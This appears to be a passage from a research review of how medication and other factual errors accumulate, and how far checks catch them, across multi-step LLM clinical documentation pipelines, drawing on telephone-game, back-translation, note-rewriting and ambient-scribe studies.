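Without repair, the share that is wrong keeps rising towards 100%. With an error rate e and a repair rate r, it levels off at e/(e + r), which is 6.25% when e is 0.02 and r is 0.3. A modest repair rate therefore makes little difference in a short pipeline but a large difference in a long one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar result from a three-state model with illustrative parameters, in which long-run success depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is low for errors that stay hidden.

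The formula uses one repair rate for all errors, which is unrealistic for medication errors. If a note says "methotrexate once a day for rheumatoid arthritis", a model with good drug knowledge may recognise the mistake and restore the weekly dose. But if an earlier step changed amlodipine 5 mg to 10 mg, the model can't tell from the sentence that the dose is wrong, because 10 mg is also an ordinary dose. A pipeline that fixes most obvious errors can therefore have a repair rate close to zero for plausible substitutions.

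Attempts at repair can also create errors. A model that habitually changes daily methotrexate to weekly will help patients with arthritis but corrupt the record of a cancer patient whose regimen includes daily doses. This habit raises both r and e in the formula.

### What a later step cannot recover

Why repair is so difficult without the source follows from a general result in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let S be the source, X₁ the first step's output, and X₂ a second output produced from X₁ alone. The mutual information I(S; X) measures, in bits, how much a text X reveals about the source. The inequality states that

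> I(S; X₁) ≥ I(S; X₂)

Rewriting a text can preserve or lose information about the source, but it cannot add any. Suppose the source dose of amlodipine is equally likely to be 5 mg or 10 mg, so the dose carries one bit of information. If each step swaps the two doses 10% of the time, the first output retains 0.53 bits about the source dose and the second retains 0.32.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to models that pass messages to each other and prove a version in terms of errors. If Pₑ(X) is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve from X, then

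> Pₑ(X₁) ≤ Pₑ(X₂)

Anyone who has X₁ can infer the source dose at least as well as someone who has only X₂, because they can run the second step to produce X₂ and then use whatever method that person uses.

The methotrexate repair is consistent with this because the words "for rheumatoid arthritis" still carried information about the dosing frequency, and the model's drug knowledge let it use that information. If an earlier step had dropped the reason for treatment, a model could at best have guessed from how common each dosing frequency is.

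The proof compares models that make the best possible use of their input, but real models overlook facts in long inputs. Tran and Kiela show that when this happens, the inequality no longer guarantees that a single model with everything in its input will beat a well-designed sequence. A step that extracts the medicines from hundreds of hospital notes could therefore help the next step, even though it discards information. In Tran and Kiela's tests on general-knowledge questions, a single model matched or beat the sequences at equal reasoning budgets, except at the smallest budget.

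How much information a step loses also depends on its task. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) built a chain of three models in which the last never saw the original text. Fernandez converted each text to a numerical representation of its meaning and measured how far apart the texts from different categories were. For political claims, a neutral rewrite left the distance almost unchanged, while a critical assessment reduced it by 10.3%. For 50 synthetic emergency cases sorted by urgency, the reduction was 9.1%. An earlier version of the paper, which used Italian prompts instead of English ones, reported 20% for the emergency cases, so the measure is sensitive to the set-up. It also does not measure changes to individual doses. Still, the results suggest that a step asked to judge or condense blurs distinctions more than one asked to report neutrally.

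### Why a check at the end can fail

A checker that reads only the final document relies on the output of earlier steps, as any later step in the pipeline does. If the source dose was 5 mg and the document lists 10 mg, the checker receives the same text it would for a patient who really takes 10 mg, so medical knowledge cannot help it tell the two cases apart.

A later step can still catch an error that contradicts the details around it, such as daily methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, for which the drug is normally taken weekly. But summaries and patient instructions tend to remove the details that would show a dose is wrong.

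*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested LLM judges on runs from a simulated health record in which AI agents looked up results and placed orders. Ghafouri planted one error, such as a tenfold dose error or swapped units, in each of 416 runs. Six open models then judged the faulty runs and their correct originals. When the judges saw only the final answer and the error had not changed it, they flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones. They also flagged 56% of the correct runs.

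When the judges saw the agent's actions and the data the record returned, they flagged the same kind of faulty run 81 percentage points more often than its correct original, and false alarms fell to 7%. Combining all six judges added only four points to the best single judge's overall result because their errors largely overlapped. The agents placed orders rather than rewriting notes, but the comparison isolates the effect of letting a checker see the underlying data.

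Checking a step's output against its input can also fail when the input is already wrong. Mishra (2026) points out in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* that the output can agree with a corrupted input, so the comparison finds nothing wrong. Mishra concludes that checks on individual steps are inherently insufficient, but this goes too far, because a check on the step that introduced the error would compare a correct input with a wrong output and could catch it. If that check misses the error, later checks will find no mismatch, because the error will be in both the input and the output.

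### The Hallucination Snowball

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how the detectability of errors changes along a pipeline. Four copies of GPT-4o mini worked in sequence to produce financial analyses. A "researcher" extracted figures from company filings, which the other three did not see. An "analyst" then calculated changes and ratios from the figures, a "writer" turned the results into a 300- to 500-word narrative, and a "reviewer" checked the narrative for consistency.

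Software planted 346 numerical errors across 140 questions immediately after the first step. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The paper describes an error passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived calculation, part of a narrative, and "invisible" in an approved report. In the paper's example, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes a false growth rate, then a sentence about supply-chain disruption, which the reviewer approves as sound reasoning.

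After each step, GPT-4o checked the text for errors without seeing the source, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with the true values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o without the source | Number matcher with true values | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
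| Reviewer's final report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most between the first two texts and hardly changed at the end, where the reviewer mostly left the text unchanged. In the final report, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both instruments. Some of these may have dropped out of the text, since in a later run without checks, about 39% of the planted errors were no longer in the final report.

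That later experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, now running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end. With a number matcher after the last step, 58.4% remained. When the same matcher ran after each of the first three steps and passed corrections on to the next model, 16.2% remained.

Singh and Pawar's comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The final check could flag errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have lowered survival, and the 2.3-point difference may be chance variation between runs. The first experiment is more informative about late checking. Given the true values, the matcher still caught 67.1% of the errors in the final report, so a late check that could block or correct a report might have done much better than 58.4%.

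The paper calculates an "escape probability", the share of errors missed, for each of the three matchers. It rises from 24.6% to 48.3% and then 89.3%. The widths of the confidence intervals are consistent with dividing by all 346 errors at every stage, including those that earlier corrections had already removed. The last column of the next table divides each detection rate by the share of errors still in the text.

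| Check after | Errors flagged | Escape probability | Errors still in the text | Flagged, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

Errors become harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but the 89.3% figure greatly overstates how much harder. The paper also multiplies the three escape probabilities to predict that 10.6% of errors survive, but 23.1% passed all three checks. The second and third checks together caught only about 6% of the errors that the first had missed, probably because three copies of the same program miss the same errors. Fewer than 23.1% survived to the end because some errors disappeared without being flagged.

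### From financial figures to doses

Singh and Pawar expect the same mechanism in medical summaries but say the rates would need to be measured separately. The comparison with doses is closest where a clinical document turns facts into narrative. For example, "methotrexate 10 mg once a week" might become "stable on low-dose methotrexate", which leaves a checker no number or frequency to match. A medication list normally repeats the dose unchanged, so detection should decline more slowly there than it did in the financial reports.

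Plausible errors are probably a bigger problem for doses than for financial figures. Singh and Pawar also gave the researcher's altered figures to four other models, which had to find the errors without the source. The models caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher or lower. Changing amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg is a 100% increase, far larger than any change in the experiment, but 10 mg is still a standard dose.

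Software that only matches numbers would also miss some of the most dangerous medication errors. Replacing "once a week" with "once a day" changes no digits, and neither does dropping the word "stopped". To catch these errors, software would have to compare frequency and status as separate fields against a source. Company filings remain available for this kind of check, but a clinic may have deleted the recording in which the doctor stated the dose.

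Correction can also fail. In 87 of 266 interventions, the matcher caused the wrong figure to be removed, but the next model did not insert the right one. In a medication list, that would turn a wrong dose into a missing one. A missing dose is easier to notice, but the patient's next prescriber would still have to find out the correct dose.

### A chain in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors decreased along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten public topics, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. They split every response into individual claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that reference facts supported less. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

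The paper models the score at step i as hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ, where α is the share carried over from the previous step and δ is what the new step adds. This is the repair formula in other symbols, with α equal to 1 − e − r and δ equal to e. Errors along such a chain tend towards a long-run level, so a chain that starts with many errors can improve, but one that starts with a perfect source can only get worse.

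The models in this experiment also had an advantage that later steps in a clinical pipeline often lack. Each received the original question and all earlier answers, and could draw on what it had learned about the topic in training. The data processing inequality therefore did not limit it to the information in the previous output. In a clinical pipeline, training cannot supply patient-specific facts such as a patient's amlodipine dose.

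Some of the decrease came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and that Llama 3, which had the lowest hallucination score of the three models, always went third. In a separate test that changed the order, the final score was 0.326 to 0.338 when GPT-5.3 went last, compared with its average of 0.418 when it went first. Building on earlier answers seems to have helped, but by less than the headline decrease.

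Jamshidi and colleagues also traced what happened to claims from one model to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Unsupported claim kept | 21.3% |
| Unsupported claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Unsupported claim amplified | 7.3% |
| Correct claim damaged or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Transformed in another way | 1.6% |

The 35.2% figure is close to the repair rate of 0.3 in the worked example, but it comes from models that had access to the question and prior knowledge of the subject. It is therefore better read as an optimistic estimate for a clinical step without access to the source.

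The improvement came with a drop in average factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-model chains, which the paper links to deleted and overcorrected claims. A hallucination score falls when a model removes a doubtful statement, even if the statement was true. In a medication list, a model could likewise remove amlodipine's link to the ankle swelling because the wording was uncertain, which would reduce the number of unsupported claims but add an omission.

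## Experiments that process the same text repeatedly

Researchers can observe how errors accumulate by giving a model a text, feeding its output back in as the next input, and comparing each version with the original. These experiments are often called telephone games, after the children's game of whispering a message along a line. Most use news articles or other general text. Two groups used real hospital documents, but neither measured errors in medicines separately. Each chain also repeated one task, such as translation, whereas a clinical pipeline combines several.

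### A human baseline

People also lose information when they pass it on. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had crowd workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker cut the abstract to about 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or roughly ten words. Eight separate chains started from each abstract.

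Even an error-free ten-word summary leaves out most of a trial. To separate this loss from accumulated error, other workers shortened the original abstract directly to each of the same five lengths. Only workers in the chains could inherit mistakes and omissions from a previous summary, so the difference between the groups at a given length is the effect of passing the text along.

The researchers listed the main facts in each abstract, and graders judged whether each summary stated them fully, partly, wrongly or not at all. At the same length, the chains conveyed the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries. The chains also gave more space to less important facts. In the 64-character summaries, details about the participants made up 29% of the fully preserved facts in the chains and 14% in the direct summaries, while conclusions made up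 4% in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries. A worker who sees only a short summary probably can't tell which details mattered most in the original.

One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but a lower risk once the analysis accounted for smoking. In one chain of summaries written by people, the last summary contradicted this conclusion. An earlier summary in that chain had changed the number of women in the study from 173,141 to 173,131, so people make plausible substitutions too.

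The more steps a key phrase had already survived, the more likely it was to survive the next one, but whole facts became less likely to survive. A key phrase can remain in a sentence that has become wrong, so software that only matches words or numbers can miss the error. Summaries that stayed closer to the original wording lost less in later steps, which supports copying medication lists verbatim.

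Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic preserved more facts when they shortened the original abstract, but not significantly more when they shortened someone else's summary of it. This fits the information-theoretic limit on what a later step can recover.

An intermediate summary can also help, because a short, clear text is easier to work from than a dense abstract. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries based on the best text from the previous round, these preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as direct summaries did, except for the summarized study's conclusion and main intervention. However, the researchers identified the best summaries after grading them all, which a pipeline without checks cannot do.

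Language models may also benefit from splitting a task into steps. *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* cites earlier work by the same team on rewriting discharge notes at a sixth-grade reading level. In that work, summarising the note and then simplifying the summary gave better and more understandable results than doing both in one step. An extra step is therefore not always harmful, though a text that is easier to understand can still omit a medication dose.

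### A hundred rounds of translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used repeated back-translation, translating English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles. The two main models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

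Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each English version into small statements and checked them against the original. The score is the share of statements that the original supports, so it doesn't penalise omissions.

In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story through Thai. By round 10, the text described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine, and by round 100, a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same in every round, but the currency and the reason for the payment changed. The equivalent error in a medication list would be a correct "10 mg" next to the wrong drug.

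The loss depended heavily on the language. The table lists the average rate at which the score fell for news articles.

| Intermediate language | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates are useful for comparing languages but can't be the average loss per round over the whole chain, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times. Mohamed and colleagues contrast languages in Latin script with those in other scripts. Vietnamese uses Latin script, yet with Mistral it did slightly worse than Chinese, so script alone doesn't explain the pattern. Their other explanation, that the models were trained on less text in some languages, fits better.

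The researchers also tested chains in which Llama and Mistral shared the translation work, but adding a second model brought no clear benefit. When the text was translated through Thai, the loss was smaller than with Mistral alone but larger than with Llama alone. Through French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model alone.

Statements lost support faster when each round used more languages. After 10 rounds, the original text still supported 6.3% of the statements when each round passed through French and Thai, compared with 5.4% when it also passed through Chinese and German. The extra translations may explain the difference, because the texts had been translated 30 times in the first chain and 50 times in the second. By round 100, both chains were down to about 4%.

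In a smaller test without translation, the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English, with instructions to preserve their full meaning. Factual accuracy still fell steadily and had not levelled off after 100 rounds.

### Temperature and stricter prompts

Mohamed and colleagues tested two simple remedies on 30 news articles with Llama. The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. At a temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed almost constant, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This is probably because a model that nearly always picks the most probable word soon produces a text that further rounds of translation leave unchanged. This prevents new errors, but any error from the first two rounds remains.

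The second remedy was a stricter prompt. The simplest prompt only told the model to translate, while the most detailed one gave explicit rules for preserving the meaning. More constrained prompts preserved more facts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovac and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for other properties of text, such as toxicity and length. Chains with open-ended instructions drifted more strongly towards the model's own tendencies than chains with narrow ones. A pipeline step told to "write a helpful overview" is therefore probably riskier than one that copies a medication list into a new layout.

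### Which details disappear first

The prompt mattered even more in Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They passed an invented 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 rounds of Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details.

On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 rounds, after which the text hardly changed. The text also shrank to about 50 words. As a final step, the researchers had the model rewrite it for a human reader, but this restored almost none of the lost details.

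The town's name always survived, and the project's cost usually did. Percentages, quotations, hedges and the project's duration mostly disappeared, with half of the hedges gone after one round. A detail's role in the story probably mattered more than its type, since the cost was the article's main number while the percentages came from a survey and an older project. If the same holds for clinical text, the dose of the main drug would be more likely to survive than the dose of a drug mentioned in passing. But this was one article with one duration, so it is weak evidence about whether "for seven days" would survive in a prescription.

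The instruction to select important parts makes omissions inevitable. The study had no group that shortened the article directly to 50 words, so it can't separate the effects of compression and accumulated error, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could. A hundred rounds is also far more than any hospital uses. The shape of the curve is more relevant than its end point, because if most of the damage occurs in the early rounds, a five-step pipeline gets no benefit from the later stability.

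Participants in the same project rated texts that had gone through 100 rounds as more credible and polished than the originals, but they remembered fewer facts from the shortened versions.

### How certainty changes

Even if a fact survives, changes in wording can make it sound more certain. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) tracked such changes in 600 BBC News articles over 12 rounds of back-translation, with 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges such as "may" became rarer. Factive expressions, which present a statement as true, became more common, as did expressions that refer to evidence.

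The texts also became more formal. Passive sentences that name who acted, such as "the drug was stopped by the cardiologist", declined disproportionately. If a clinical note lost "by the cardiologist", the next doctor would be unsure whom to ask about restarting the drug.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, ran a similar test on medical text. They took 800 sentences from radiology reports, half chosen because they expressed uncertainty, and had five models paraphrase each sentence five times in a row. In one example, a report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

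Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain barely changed over the rounds for any of the models. In scientific sentences, by contrast, most of the change happened in the first round.

These rates are far higher than the maximum of 0.6% that Liu and colleagues found for planted diagnoses, but Belem and colleagues counted any increase in certainty, not only possibilities that became confirmed diagnoses. Isolated sentences may also be a harder test than whole documents. When the models rewrote complete findings sections, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences, although nobody had checked the scoring method for whole documents against human judgement.

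Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the sentences. Its ratings matched the average of 129 human raters better than a typical individual rater's did. But the raters often disagreed with one another, so small differences between models mean little. Larger models weren't consistently better. In a single paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku.

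Certainty doesn't always increase. Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 rounds, all ten had moved close to the same moderate level, so the most certain versions had become more tentative. In the radiology test, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Models may shift text towards a default tone, which would mostly raise the certainty of heavily hedged clinical text.

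The remedies that preserved facts worked less well for preserving certainty. Always choosing the most probable word increased the rate of certainty changes by 9% to 20% in a single rewrite, perhaps because confident wording is often the most probable. A hospital that lowers the temperature to protect doses could therefore make "rash possibly due to penicillin" more likely to lose its "possibly". Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the rate of certainty changes in paraphrases of scientific sentences from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases and decreases about equally common, so the average certainty of the texts would look right even though about four in ten sentences had changed.

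### Rewriting hospital notes

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) reports the largest experiment with clinical notes. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrased 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified US hospital records. The models processed each note either as a whole or in chunks of about 150 words.

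The researchers checked facts in a sample of 10 radiology reports and 15 discharge summaries, five of which had more than 2,000 words. Gemini 2.5 split the originals and the rewrites by Llama and Mistral into individual facts and compared those facts. Precision is the share of facts in the rewrite that the original supports, so fabrications and substitutions lower it. Recall is the share of facts in the original that the rewrite preserves, so omissions lower it.

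| Model and method | Notes checked | Precision | Recall | Facts per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole note | All 25 | 90.3% | 58.7% | 68 |
| Llama, whole note | 5 long notes | 90.4% | 30.9% | 101 |
| Llama, chunks | 5 long notes | 86.8% | 79.4% | 297 |
| Mistral, whole note | All 25 | 97.2% | 81.2% | 105 |
| Mistral, whole note | 5 long notes | 95.9% | 71.9% | 186 |
| Mistral, chunks | 5 long notes | 93.8% | 77.9% | 251 |

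Llama lost more than two-thirds of the facts in the five long notes in a single pass, while its precision stayed the same as for the full sample. A clinician who checked only whether the rewritten statements were true would not have noticed the loss. Mistral lost far fewer facts from the same notes, so the result depends strongly on the model. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long documents much better.

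The prompt may also have contributed, because it requested "a diverse paraphrase" in high-quality clinical English without explicitly instructing the model to keep every detail. When Liu and colleagues prepared control texts for their planted-diagnosis experiment, they told the model to keep every finding, value, date and medication, and the certainty of each statement. A hospital would presumably use a prompt closer to theirs, which should improve recall.

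### The trade-off with chunks

Splitting long notes into chunks raised Llama's recall from 31% to 79%, because the model had less text to track at once. Precision fell by less than four percentage points, but the chunked rewrites contained almost three times as many facts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 10 unsupported facts per long note when Llama rewrote it whole and 39 when it worked in chunks. For Mistral, the figures are about 8 and 16.

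Many of these errors occur because the model lacks context. Suppose one chunk lists "amlodipine 5 mg" and a later chunk says that the team stopped all blood-pressure medicines. A model given only the first chunk may write that the patient still takes amlodipine, which is a status error. Overlapping the chunks or attaching a short list of current treatments to each one might help, but Liu, Soni and Nguyen didn't test either.

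In one of the listed errors, a patient had a blood test related to iron, and the rewrite stated that iron supplements had treated the patient's anaemia. Another rewrite included simvastatin among the adjusted medicines, although nobody had adjusted it. A third gave a breathing rate of 142 per minute, a number from the patient's blood pressure reading. One author with a background in medical informatics classified the examples, so they illustrate kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

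In an automated comparison of medical terms, drug names and related terms were also among the five types of concept most often added in the rewrites. Some of these may have been general words such as "medication" replacing more specific terms, so the models didn't necessarily invent treatments.

### Five rounds and the limits of coarse tests

Liu, Soni and Nguyen also had the models rewrite their own output over five rounds. They measured the effect through two tasks rather than by counting facts after each round. They trained software to use the rewritten notes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days and to assign diagnosis codes. Readmission prediction stayed stable over the five rounds. Diagnosis coding got progressively worse, in some cases by a large margin, but never collapsed.

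The same difference appeared after a single rewrite. The coding software's score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 on the original notes. Depending on the model, it was between 0.45 and 0.52 on notes rewritten whole and between 0.52 and 0.55 on notes rewritten in chunks. Predictions of readmission and in-hospital death hardly changed.

Coarse tasks may not reveal lost detail because they need only a general picture. A readmission prediction has two possible answers, and many parts of a discharge summary point to the same one, such as the patient's age, the number of illnesses, and the complications during the stay. If a rewrite drops one of these clues, the others remain. But diagnosis coding involves almost 8,000 codes, and some depend on a detail that appears only once in the note.

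Two features of the experiment make the stable result even less reassuring. With the original notes, the readmission software scored only about 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it had little accuracy to lose. The researchers also trained and tested the software on rewritten notes, which let it adapt to systematic changes in wording, but a doctor who reads the note gets no such training.

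Even diagnosis coding is poor at detecting medication errors. Suppose a rewrite changes the invented patient's methotrexate from once a week to once a day. The diagnosis code for rheumatoid arthritis stays the same, and the readmission prediction probably does too. A hospital that evaluated a pipeline with either task could miss a potentially fatal dose in its notes and conclude that repeated rewriting was harmless.

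### Evidence on medicines in long clinical chains

Searches of PubMed, preprints and the wider web found no study that tracks doses or adverse effects through three or more steps of a clinical pipeline. One may exist, but for now the view that medication errors accumulate along such pipelines is based on theory and on experiments that each lack an important element.

Singh and Pawar tracked planted numbers through four different steps. This is closer to a hospital pipeline than repeated translation is, but the numbers came from company accounts. Singh and colleagues counted invented doses, but they tested only one rewrite and grouped doses with vital signs and laboratory values. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues included adverse effects in their categories of facts, but these were trial results that people had summarised, not one patient's reaction to a drug.

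*MedBench v5* (2026) tested three models on clinical cases over several turns, withholding information, delaying it or introducing contradictions. These changes had little effect on how often the models made new unsupported claims, but they made the models more likely to keep earlier unsupported claims and use them in later diagnostic reasoning. This is some evidence that errors propagate in medical tasks, although the models were continuing one case instead of passing documents along.

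The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to hospital pipelines. Many of the models were small or old, and some chains had far more rounds than a clinical pipeline has steps. But experiments that repeat one task may underestimate the loss in a pipeline whose tasks vary. Information that survives one paraphrase tends to survive the next, while a record summary and patient instructions leave out different details.

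A direct test would start with consultations in which every dose, frequency, status and adverse effect is known. Researchers would run them through the scribe, record summary, discharge summary and patient instructions, checking each detail after every step. They would also need patient instructions of the same length written directly from the consultation, the kind of control that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a missing dose was lost in an earlier step or left out because the instructions were short.

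## From conversation to clinical note

The most direct evidence on the clinical pipeline covers the two steps of an ambient scribe, speech recognition and note writing. Nearly all the studies used simulated consultations, so researchers could compare each note with a known conversation. Evidence from real consultations comes mainly from doctors' own reports.

### How a misheard word becomes a fluent sentence

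Several word sequences can fit the same stretch of audio, especially when people talk fast, interrupt each other or use specialist terms, as the review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains. The software picks one based on the sound and what it has learned about which words usually occur together. If the transcript contains only the chosen words, the second model receives no information about other versions that were almost as likely.

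Suppose a doctor says "prednisolone, fifteen milligrams" and the software transcribes "fifty". The language model then writes "prednisolone 50 mg once daily" in the plan. Doctors prescribe this steroid at both doses, for different illnesses. Someone reading "fifty" in a transcript might remember that it is easily confused with "fifteen", but "50 mg" in a list gives no such hint. The language model also removes the hesitations and broken grammar that can mark a doubtful passage.

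*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026), written by two cardiologists at an Amsterdam hospital, describes two examples of this error. Their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". The first is obviously wrong, but the second is grammatical, sounds like a symptom and leaves no sign that a medicine was mentioned. Both examples are anecdotes, and the paper doesn't report how often such errors occurred.

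Meijer and de Jong explain that the scribe at this hospital also has access to the patient's record, so it can match a spoken "diuretic" to a documented prescription for furosemide 20 mg once daily. A medication list could help correct misheard drug names in the same way. But the list may be out of date, and if a patient says they have halved the dose, the model must not restore the old one. The article does not test this.

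In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several clinicians described correcting misspelled names of less common drugs, including chemotherapy infusions. They linked these errors to accents and unclear audio. Some drafts also attributed words to the wrong person. For example, a spouse's transplant became part of the patient's history.

### How many transcript errors reach the note

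In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) measured how many transcription errors reach the note by playing recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes in a quiet room. Four of the scribes produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. On average, 19.5% of these errors did affect it, so the language models corrected or left out the rest. They can often do this because people repeat themselves and other parts of the conversation supply context.

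These figures imply that about three transcript errors per visit reached the note. The notes averaged 16.4 errors per visit, although that figure includes the fifth scribe, which was much less accurate than the others. The researchers counted errors in transcripts and notes by different methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the notes' errors arose in the writing step. About three-quarters of them were omissions.

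Transcription errors in medicine names seem harder for a model to correct than most. A model can often restore a garbled "chest pain" from the sentences around it, but they offer few clues to a brand name that occurs once. Medication errors were the most common theme across the five scribes, and Anderson and colleagues traced many of them to the transcripts. One note left out Stalevo, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, and replaced entacapone, one of its ingredients, with an anticonvulsant.

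Of the 13 errors that the assessors thought could cause severe harm or death, five involved medicines. Two scribes omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error rated as potentially fatal concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor planned immediate admission and 4.5 g of the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam, but the note listed admission as something to consider and made antibiotics conditional on a confirmed infection, without naming the drug or dose. That scribe supplied no proper transcript, so it is unclear which step introduced the error.

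### Adding noise to 272 consultations

The usual accuracy measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

> WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Word error rate counts every word equally, so dropping "um" adds as much error as changing "week" to "day" in a methotrexate dose. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading this measure can be. The study added background noise to 272 recorded English consultations, about 52 hours in total, from a dataset of simulated clinical examinations. The speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned each transcript into structured documentation.

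The language model's instructions, output format and settings were the same in every run. Both models always selected the most probable output, which largely removed random variation. Differences between the clean and noisy results should therefore come from the noise.

Jiang and colleagues added two types of noise to the consultation audio, steady sound from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and people talking in the background. They mixed in each type at signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 10 and 5 decibels, which make the consultation about 32, 10 and 3 times as powerful as the noise.

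To create a reference, GPT-5.2 split the human transcripts into individual facts, which physicians then corrected and completed. GPT-5.2 also scored each output against these facts on a 1 to 5 scale. The paper defines an output as unsafe if it scores 1 or 2, which requires at least one error that could plausibly increase risk to the patient. Software separately counted consultations in which noise had introduced a new, unsupported safety flag, such as a warning sign the patient never reported.

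| Added noise | Word error rate | Unsafe outputs | Consultations with a new false safety flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54% | 13.60% | Not applicable |
| Steady, 15 dB | 17.25% | 27.21% | 44.12% |
| Steady, 10 dB | 18.02% | 25.74% | 46.32% |
| Steady, 5 dB | 20.63% | 40.44% | 66.18% |
| Speech, 5 dB | 54.68% | 91.54% | 92.28% |

The mildest steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, or about seven more errors per 1,000 words, but the share of unsafe outputs doubled. Background speech was far more harmful, with 66.91% of outputs unsafe even at 15 decibels. Unlike the hum of an air conditioner, background speech contains words that a recogniser can mistake for part of the consultation.

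The paper's examples show that small changes in a transcript can alter its clinical meaning. A patient who could climb "three or four flights of stairs" could manage only "three or four steps" in the noisy transcript. Pain that had lasted two hours became pain that had lasted two days. In a conversation about a sore ankle, the first step of the pipeline added a fabricated sentence to the transcript, "I take Metformin", although the patient had not mentioned this diabetes medicine.

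Other measures would have missed much of the damage. In the mildest steady noise, the pipeline assigned 93% of consultations the same urgency level as it did without noise. As with the readmission predictions discussed earlier, a coarse result can stay the same while the details behind it change.

The paper's figures for unsafe outputs don't fit its average scores. If 27.21% of outputs scored 2 or lower, the average could be at most 4.18, even if all the others scored 5, but the published average is 4.45. With background speech at 15 decibels, the highest possible average is 2.99, but the published one is 3.92. Either the researchers didn't use their stated definition of "unsafe", or one of the columns is wrong. Both columns worsen with noise, so the direction is credible, but the doubling needs confirmation.

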